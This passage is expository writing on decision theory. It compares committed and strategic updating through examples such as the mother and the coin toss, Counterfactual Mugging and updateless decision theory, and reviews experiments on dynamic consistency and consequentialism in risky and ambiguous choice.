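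The effect is weaker but remains in Hanany and Klibanoff's later paper (2008), where the agent has a smoother form of ambiguity aversion. In one example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or yellow, and she thinks it equally likely that 20 or 40 are red. When she learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives 20 red balls a probability of about 42%. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule gives that possibility a weight of 46% if yellow would have paid nothing and 38% if yellow would have paid the prize. She discards neither possibility, but the weights she gives them still depend on what yellow would have paid.

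Wakker's agent never has to distort her beliefs, because she knows the probabilities and keeps them. Committed updating can also avoid distortion under ambiguity. In the 120-ball urn, when yellow pays $36, an agent who learns that the ball is not yellow can keep valuing red at $24 and black at $21, the values of her original plans calculated with every distribution in the original set. Machina and Schmeidler proposed a rule of this form in 1992. Hanany and Klibanoff reject it because the updated preferences would no longer have the maxmin form, as the example with $1 on yellow showed. The distortion therefore comes from requiring the agent's preferences to have the same form before and after the news. Without that requirement, the yellow prize can affect her choice of bet without affecting her beliefs about what the urn contains.

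## Fairness and prediction as reasons to look at the other branch

In the cases so far, the agent has looked at the other branch because of her attitude to risk or to unknown chances. A parent who wants to treat two children fairly has a different reason to look at it, and so does an agent facing someone who can predict what she would have done.

### The mother and the second toss

The fairness example comes from Machina, and Wakker retells it. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather let a coin decide than choose herself. She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin asks her to toss it again.

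Before the toss, the mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and she now faces the same two options. If she considers only what lies ahead, she should agree to his request for another toss. By the same reasoning, she should toss again after every toss, and neither child would ever get the treat.

This tree is the same as the two-holiday tree, so the mother can again value a plan at p(1 − p), where p is now Abigail's overall chance of getting the treat. Committed updating holds the plan for tails fixed, so Benjamin would have got the treat if the coin had landed tails.

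| What the mother does after heads | Abigail's overall chance | Benjamin's overall chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the treat to Abigail | ½ | ½ | 0.25 |
| Tosses again | ¼ | ¾ | 0.1875 |
| Gives the treat to Benjamin | 0 | 1 | 0 |

She therefore refuses Benjamin a second toss. It would be unfair to Abigail, who would have to win twice, while Benjamin would need to win only once.

Wakker accepts this ranking but, as with the promise to a friend, he thinks it comes from the mother's commitment and not from her attitude to risk. She announced her plan because she cares about equity and has to deal with the children. Once the announcement is part of the tree, Benjamin is the only option at node 2, and strategic updating gives the same three values as the table.

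So the example can't show that one rule is better than the other. It also leaves open why a fair-minded mother should care about a toss that is over, and whether she needs to have promised anything.

### Chances as benefits

The philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson take up the first of these questions in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), starting from an example that the economist Peter Diamond used in 1967 against John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism. On Harsanyi's view, if two people would benefit equally from a good and deserve it equally, tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to either of them. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance.

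Bradley and Stefánsson explain this preference by supposing that chances have value in themselves and that their marginal value diminishes, so a half chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat. Suppose a chance c is worth c − c²/2 to a child. The treat for certain is then worth 0.5, and a half chance is worth 0.375. The total for the two children is 0.75 if each has a half chance, 0.6875 if one has a quarter chance and the other a three-quarter chance, and 0.5 if one is certain to get the treat. Each total is 0.5 more than the corresponding value in the table, so the mother's formula is one instance of the preference Bradley and Stefánsson describe.

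Such a preference seems likely to cause dynamic inconsistency. In the test case, a decision maker can give a good to one person, or she can toss a coin between two others at a small cost to whoever wins. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But once the coin has landed, she can no longer use it to treat anyone fairly, and she could avoid the cost by giving the good to the first person. If she foresees this, she might as well not toss.

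Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, since people use coins to settle such matters all the time. They argue that a chance benefits the person who had it even if he loses. If the decision maker abandons the plan after the toss, she takes that benefit away from both people. She therefore prefers to carry out the plan when the time comes, and she can predict that she will. She is resolute without having to act against her own wishes, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice.

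Whether she still counts as a consequentialist depends on how a theorist describes the outcomes. If the description includes only who got the good, she violates consequentialism, because a past benefit affects her choice. If it also includes the chances each person had, she satisfies consequentialism formally, though perhaps not in spirit.

They reply to Benjamin that, as the table shows, a second toss would give him an overall chance of three quarters and Abigail one quarter, which would spoil the equal chances the first toss gave them. They also mention another explanation, which they consider compatible with their own, that once the coin lands heads, the treat is Abigail's, and Benjamin has no claim to it.

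The three-quarter figure assumes that Benjamin would have received the treat on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore hold the counterfactual choice fixed, as committed updating does, but they have a reason that Wakker's agent lacks. The mother cares about the chances her children really had, which depended on what she would have done.

### If the mother promised nothing

Suppose the mother said nothing before the toss. As with the holidays, strategic updating then makes her indifferent among all three options, so she could even give the treat to Benjamin. Under committed updating, her choice depends on which plan she had privately made.

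On Bradley and Stefánsson's view, what matters is whether she had settled who would win on each side before she saw the coin. There are several ways the story could go:

- She had silently decided on Abigail for heads and Benjamin for tails, and would have kept to it. Each child had a half chance, so she should refuse a second toss just as if she had announced the plan.
- She had decided nothing. The first toss gave neither child a chance of anything, and Benjamin is right to ask for another, provided she first decides what each side will mean.
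- She would have tossed again after tails too. Each child's overall chance is still one half, so a second toss is fair.

Strategic updating assumes the last case when it gives a second toss a value of 0.25. That case poorly describes a mother who had silently decided to give Benjamin the treat on tails. For her, the private plan should count as much as a promise, because the children's chances depended on what she was going to do, not on whether she told them. Announcing the plan still lets the children check that she is keeping to it, and stops her from deciding after the fact that heads had always meant Abigail.

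A fair-minded mother therefore has a reason to avoid looking at the coin too early. If she sees how it landed before she has assigned the sides, she can't use that toss to be fair. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that critics fault people who dislike ambiguity for a similar aversion to information. They think that if her concern for chances is reasonable, her reluctance to look must be too.

They do not extend the argument to Allais preferences over money, such as those of the agent in Wakker's tree. If someone wants to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, or the regret of having passed up a sure gain, a past chance event doesn't stop her from avoiding it now. They think that in the hundred-ball urn she should plan to take the sure million at the node, whatever the other balls would have paid, even if she would choose the $5 million bet in a single choice before the draw. That means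 giving up reduction instead of consequentialism. By the same reasoning, the agent at node 2 in Wakker's tree should take the $40.

This distinction between fairness and money is harder to maintain than it looks. If losing doesn't cancel the benefit of Benjamin's chance at the treat, someone might say the same of the agent's own chance at $112. Bradley and Stefánsson could answer that the mother has to balance two people's chances, whereas the agent is only looking after herself. That is a real difference in what the two women care about, but an observer couldn't tell from the structure of the trees which of them had a good reason to look at the other branch.

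### Caring about what someone else would have done

People also care about what others would have chosen in situations that never arose. Suppose a woman takes a taxi to the airport instead of asking her brother for a lift. The next time they meet, she may be warm towards him if she believes he would have said yes and cool if she believes he would have refused, even though he did nothing in either case.

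In the usual models of games, a player's payoff depends only on the moves actually made, so the woman's belief about whether her brother would have driven her could not matter. In a broader class of models, called psychological games, a payoff can also depend on what others would have done at points that play never reached. A theorist can then treat "took a taxi, with a brother who would have driven her" and "took a taxi, with a brother who would have refused" as different outcomes. With outcomes described this way, the woman is a consequentialist again.

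The woman's case doesn't require either of the updating rules. Her brother makes the choice in the other branch, so she can only form a belief about it, and that belief stays the same whether she is warm or cool. The mother's case is closer to Wakker's, because what she would have done on tails was up to her. But if she cares about it as a fact about how she treated her children, she should treat it as the woman treats her brother's answer, because after heads she can no longer adjust it to suit each option.

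### A predictor who asks for $100

In these examples, what would have happened on the other branch does not depend on what the agent does now. In Nesov's (2009) *Counterfactual Mugging*, it does. Omega, an honest being that can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, and she will never meet Omega again. Should she pay?

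Before the toss, someone who cares only about the average sum of money would value the two plans as follows:

V(pay) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

V(refuse) = 0

The agent here can be an ordinary expected utility maximiser, yet the counterfactual branch no longer cancels:

V(pay) − V(refuse) = 0.5 [u(−100) − u(0)] + 0.5 [u(10,000) − u(0)]

The second bracket comes from the branch that did not happen. It remains because the payment on heads depends on her choice on tails.

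She has nothing to decide on heads, so there is no counterfactual choice for committed updating to hold fixed or for strategic updating to adjust. Each of her options belongs to exactly one plan, and both rules give it that plan's value. She can't hold the prize on heads fixed at $10,000. Refusing would then seem to be worth $5,000, which is $50 more than paying, but no available plan combines refusing with the prize.

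The rules become relevant again if a predictor links two of an agent's own choices. An example comes from LessWrong, the discussion site where updateless decision theory developed. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless she would have made the same choice had it landed the other way. Her best plan is to choose $20 on both sides. If we add a third option of $15, committed updating holds her choice on the other side fixed at $20, so it values both $15 and $10 at nothing. Strategic updating pairs each option with the same choice on the other side, so it values them at $15 and $10. The two rules therefore rank the options differently even though she maximises expected utility, because the link between the branches is in the payoffs rather than in her preferences.

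### Should she pay once she has seen tails?

According to updateless decision theory, the agent should pay when the coin lands tails, because doing so is part of the policy that looks best by the beliefs she started with. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argues that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when the coin lands tails, you have to pay when it does.

The two better-known decision theories give less stable advice. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what it would be evidence for. Both usually recommend refusing after tails, although followers of either would have promised to pay if asked early enough. According to LessWrong, if Omega predicts by scanning the agent's brain, a causal theorist would commit to paying before the scan but not after it, even if the coin had yet to land. An evidential theorist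 would normally commit at any time until she learned the result. An updateless agent behaves as if she had already made every such commitment.

A symmetrical version makes the case for paying look stronger. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 richer every time, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. In Nesov's original problem, by contrast, the person who refuses on tails is $100 better off than the one who pays.

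The main argument against paying is that the coin has landed, Omega will not return, and the $100 buys nothing. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Nesov himself observed that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could count in favour of refusing. The same entry reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of life and often made such offers. This may be true, but regular offers would give them an ordinary reason to pay, since a refusal today could cost them $10,000 tomorrow, so their agreement would be little evidence about an offer that comes only once.

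Another of Nesov's commenters tried to make the single offer more familiar. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You aren't around, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. But others replied that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he didn't make the prize depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

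A more damaging objection is that the case for paying depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose another being, No-mega, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. The agent must choose a policy before she knows which of them she will meet. If p is the chance that she will meet No-mega, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%.

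Defenders of paying reply that she has met Omega and has no reason to expect No-mega. But then she is using something she has learned while ignoring that the coin landed tails. If she ignores only the coin's result, she should pay. If she also ignores Omega's existence, the answer depends on how likely each being was. If she ignores nothing, she should refuse. In Wakker's trees, the first node specifies what the agent knew when she made her plan. Nesov's agent never made a plan, so an updateless theorist has to choose a starting point for her and defend it.

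The policy also has drawbacks when other people are predicting. In another example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. He steals something small anyway, and carrying out the threat would now only hurt her. Under standard game theory she should let it go, but under updateless decision theory she should carry out the threat, provided people seldom steal from someone who does so. Anyone who pays Omega because it is best to be the kind of person who pays will need a reason not to accept the same argument for carrying out Alice's threat.

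One way to justify paying gives no weight to an unrealised branch. If Omega predicts the agent's choice by simulating her in detail, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, the coin may really have landed heads, and her decision to pay may earn the $10,000. A causal or evidential theorist who takes this possibility seriously can also decide to pay.

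## What people do when a branch is ruled out

Committed and strategic updating both describe agents whose choices after heads can depend on what would have happened after tails. To find out whether people choose this way, experimenters offer the same pair of options, usually a sure sum and a gamble, in three versions:

- Planned: the person commits herself to an option before a chance event that may leave her with neither.
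- Final: she chooses after the chance event has gone her way.
- Isolated: she makes the choice by itself, with no chance event before it.

A consequentialist makes the same choice in the final and isolated versions, and a resolute agent makes the same choice in the planned and final ones.

### Before and after the chance event

The versions can differ for anyone who shows the common ratio effect, a relative of the Allais paradox. The agent in Wakker's tree, for example, prefers £8 for sure to an 80% chance of £14, which is worth about £7.95 to her. But if both chances are divided by four, she prefers the 20% chance of £14 to the 25% chance of £8.

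Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested choices of this kind with real money. Each participant made one choice in one version. Of the 51 people who planned, 57% took the gamble, compared with 38% of the 50 who chose in isolation. Planned choices also differed significantly from final ones, but final and isolated choices did not differ significantly.

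*Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments in which 208 students each faced all three versions. In the first four, a student moved through a tree with four chance events. Before each event, she could stop and take 4 cents, or pay a cent for an 84% chance of moving on. If she got through all four, she chose between 50 cents for sure and a gamble with equal chances of winning $1.20 or having to do 10 to 50 addition problems. The fifth experiment replaced the arithmetic with larger sums of money and delayed all payments until the end, so that impatience couldn't explain any differences. The table shows how often the students took the gamble.

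| Students | Planned | Final | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue, arithmetic as the penalty | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Indiana, arithmetic as the penalty | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Indiana, larger sums | 61% | 50% | 44% |

Planned choices differed from both final and isolated choices in every group. In both Indiana groups, final choices were five or six points closer to the planned ones than isolated choices were, but neither difference was statistically significant.

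Busemeyer and colleagues gave the students each problem more than once, so they could also measure how often students changed their answer to exactly the same question. When the repeat came much later, students changed their answer nearly 30% of the time. The rate of change was about 8 percentage points higher between planned and final choices, but only 1 point higher between isolated and final choices.

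Busemeyer and colleagues favour an explanation based on how close a person is to the outcomes, not on the ruled-out branches. They suggest that rewards and penalties both weigh more heavily as a person gets closer to them, and that for most people the penalty's weight grows faster. A student four steps away from the arithmetic problems is therefore more willing to risk them than one who is about to face them.

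In an older study that doesn't fit these findings, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) found no difference between planned and isolated choices in a two-stage problem. Participants chose differently when the experimenters multiplied out the two stages into a single gamble, which suggests that participants violated reduction. Busemeyer and colleagues wondered whether plans and isolated choices diverge only when a problem has more than two stages, but the 1998 experiment also had only two.

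### Choices after surviving a risk

A later experiment tested consequentialism more directly. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, offered people £8 for sure or an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. The others first had to survive a 75% risk of ending up with nothing. Some of them picked one of eight squares on a screen, six of which were losing, while others had to pick six of eight squares without hitting the only losing one.

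The losing side of the tree paid nothing and offered no choice, so committed and strategic updating make the same prediction. Both predict that an agent with the preferences in Wakker's tree will take the £8 if she faces no prior risk, but the gamble if she has survived one.

Of the 377 participants, 144 got to choose. Among them, 27 of the 48 who faced no prior risk chose the gamble (56%), as did 24 of the 50 who survived a single pick (48%) and 24 of the 46 who survived six (52%). The differences were not significant and were in the opposite direction to the prediction.

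The participants did not simply maximise expected utility. In a set of hypothetical questions, 54% preferred a 75% chance of £30 to a sure £18, rising to 88% when both chances were divided by five. If the survivors had counted the risk they had already passed, one might have expected a large rise in the main task too. The data are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 11 points, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed in samples of this size. The size of the expected rise is also uncertain, because halving the chances in another set of questions made no difference.

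Cubitt and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices. Only four of the 144 mentioned anything that had already happened. One of them wrote, "I don't believe I'm lucky enough to get it right twice".

### Two properties with one name

Researchers use the term "dynamic consistency" for two different properties. One is that a person makes the same choice whether she has to commit before a chance event or can wait until after it. Cubitt and colleagues (1998) called this timing independence and found that people violated it. The other is follow-through, where she carries out the plan she made at the start. Expected utility maximisers have both properties, but other agents can have one without the other.

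*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) gives an example. At the start, a person can take a gamble that pays £31 with 25% probability and £1 otherwise. If she goes on instead, she has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for sure and an 80% chance of £50. Suppose that at the start her favourite plan is to go on and then gamble on the £50, but that she prefers the £30 when she considers the second choice alone.

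- If she is naive, she goes on, intending to gamble, and then takes the £30. She ends up with a 25% chance of £30 and otherwise nothing, which is £1 less in either case than the offer she turned down.
- If she is resolute, she goes on and gambles.
- If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would take the £30, so she settles at the start.

The sophisticated person follows her plan, but she violates timing independence because she would have committed herself to the gamble if she could. An experimenter who compares commitments with later choices would therefore call her dynamically inconsistent. Conversely, someone who makes the same choices before and after a chance event may still make a plan that she doesn't follow, if she wrongly expects to ignore the ruled-out branch.

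It is also harder to test whether people follow through on their plans, because plans are hard to observe. Hey and Lotito point out that someone who is merely asked for her plan has no incentive to report it honestly, and the question may prompt her to make one. If the experimenter makes her answer binding, she cannot abandon it.

In most of Busemeyer and colleagues' trials, a computer carried out the planned choices, so the comparison with final choices tested timing independence. In two experiments, students instead stated a plan and could change it when they reached the top of the same tree. The two answers were equally likely to count. These students changed their minds only about 5 percentage points more often than students who stated the same plan twice. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, but the students could easily remember what they had just said, which may have made them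 more likely to repeat it.

### Inferring how people plan

Hey and Lotito tried to infer people's plans from what they would pay to play a decision tree. Fifty students at York made decisions in 12 trees and bid for each tree in an auction. Someone who expects to abandon the best plan should bid less than someone who expects to keep to it. Hey and Lotito fitted a rank-dependent model to each student's 24 responses and classified the student as the type that matched best. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Of the 28 whose preferences clearly differed from expected utility, they classified 15 as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated.

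The finding that few people are sophisticated is more secure than the finding about how many are naive and how many are resolute. A naive student expects to follow her plan, so she bids exactly what a resolute student with the same preferences would. Only choices made after a chance event can directly distinguish the two types, and each student made at most six such choices. Hey and Lotito themselves say that people give different answers to a repeated question 25% to 35% of the time.

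Even so, 20 resolute students are more than one would expect from the experiment with the squares. Hey and Lotito were surprised too. They suggest that the students had time to find a good strategy, because they spent 15 minutes on each set of four trees and could practise as much as they liked.

Several later experiments also sort people into types. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, had people make two decisions separated by a random event, and added a myopic type. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, had people divide a sum of money twice without knowing the chances. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* also sorts people into types and tests how they revise their beliefs. It rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of the participants.

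Investors seem to show more foresight than Hey and Lotito's students. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared people's initial plans with their later decisions in brokerage records and experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they cashed in gains early and chased losses. More of them accepted a risk when they could commit to their initial plan, as one would expect if some knew they might not follow it. But a gain or loss changes how much money a person has, so these reversals don't show that people care about branches that chance has ruled out.

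### An urn with a choice on both branches

In the experiments with known chances, the branch that chance ruled out never contained a decision. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, used a tree with a decision on that branch. A bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each hundred had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, with the same unknown number of blue cards in both. Participants chose a colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and a colour, possibly the same, to bet on if it was even. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again. A winning bet paid €10.

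Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, however many are blue. Betting on red for both wins on 66. Suppose a person who judges every plan by its worst case has chosen blue for odd and yellow for even, and the card is odd. The two rules then value her options as follows, in winning cards out of 200:

| Bet on the odd card | Committed value | Strategic value |
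|---|---|---|
| Blue | 67 | 67 |
| Red | 33 | 66 |
| Yellow | 0 | 67 |

Committed updating requires her to keep blue. Strategic updating also allows yellow, because choosing yellow for odd and blue for even would have been an equally good plan. Neither rule requires her to switch to red.

Yet most people in this position switched to red. Of the 157 participants, 51 were averse to ambiguity according to a separate test, and 22 of those had planned one of the two hedges. After learning whether the card was odd or even, 17 switched to red, 4 kept their colour, and 1 switched between blue and yellow, which only strategic updating allows.

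Of the 51 ambiguity-averse participants, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Some satisfied both only because they always bet on red, which gave them one fewer winning card than a hedge. Bleichrodt and colleagues compared their results with those of Dominiak and colleagues, who asked people in 2012 to imagine receiving information about an urn. In both studies, 73% of participants satisfied consequentialism.

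This is good evidence against both rules as descriptions of how most people choose. However, the participants didn't know they would choose again, so they had no reason to prepare for it. Giving up the hedge also cost very little, since one card in 200 is worth 5 cents on average.

### A test that could separate the rules

Committed and strategic updating select the same option when one plan is best, so an agent's choices from a known menu can show whether the ruled-out branch matters to her, but not which rule she uses. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to learn how she ranks the options she rejects. No published experiment appears to have done this.

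Wakker's tree would be suitable if Y paid $108 instead of $100. With the original payoffs, a consequentialist at node 1 ranks Z above Y, which is also the ranking under strategic updating. With the higher payoff, she would rank Y above Z, while the rankings under both updating rules would stay the same. The experimenter could then compare three conditions after heads, with different people in each.

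| Condition | Consequentialist | Committed updating | Strategic updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is available | Y above Z | Y above Z | Z above Y |
| X is missing, announced before the toss | Y above Z | Z above Y | Z above Y |
| X is missing, discovered after the toss | Y above Z | Y above Z | Z above Y, or Y above Z if she holds A fixed |

Someone who takes Z after an announcement but Y after a surprise would show that she cares about her counterfactual decision as well as the payoffs on the other branch. But choices after a surprise do little to distinguish between the rules, because Wakker agrees that she should then hold A fixed.

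The two rules clearly disagree only when X is available, and in that condition the experimenter can't make the ranking of Y and Z affect what people receive. If he tells people before the toss that X will occasionally be withdrawn, and that they will then get whichever of Y and Z they ranked higher, both rules recommend Y. If he mentions the withdrawal only after the toss, he creates the surprise condition. He therefore has to ask for a ranking with no money at stake, and people may not think hard about an option they know they won't take.

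He would also have to find people who, before the toss, rank XA first, prefer ZB to YA, and prefer YA to ZA. Wakker's agent values XA at only 47 cents more than ZB, which is far too little given how often people change their answers, so the payoffs would need adjusting for each participant.

Each participant should also make only one real choice. Many experimenters ask for several and pay for one at random, but the unpaid choices are then ruled-out branches, which can affect the answers of anyone whose preferences aren't separable. Cubitt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by giving each person a single paid task.
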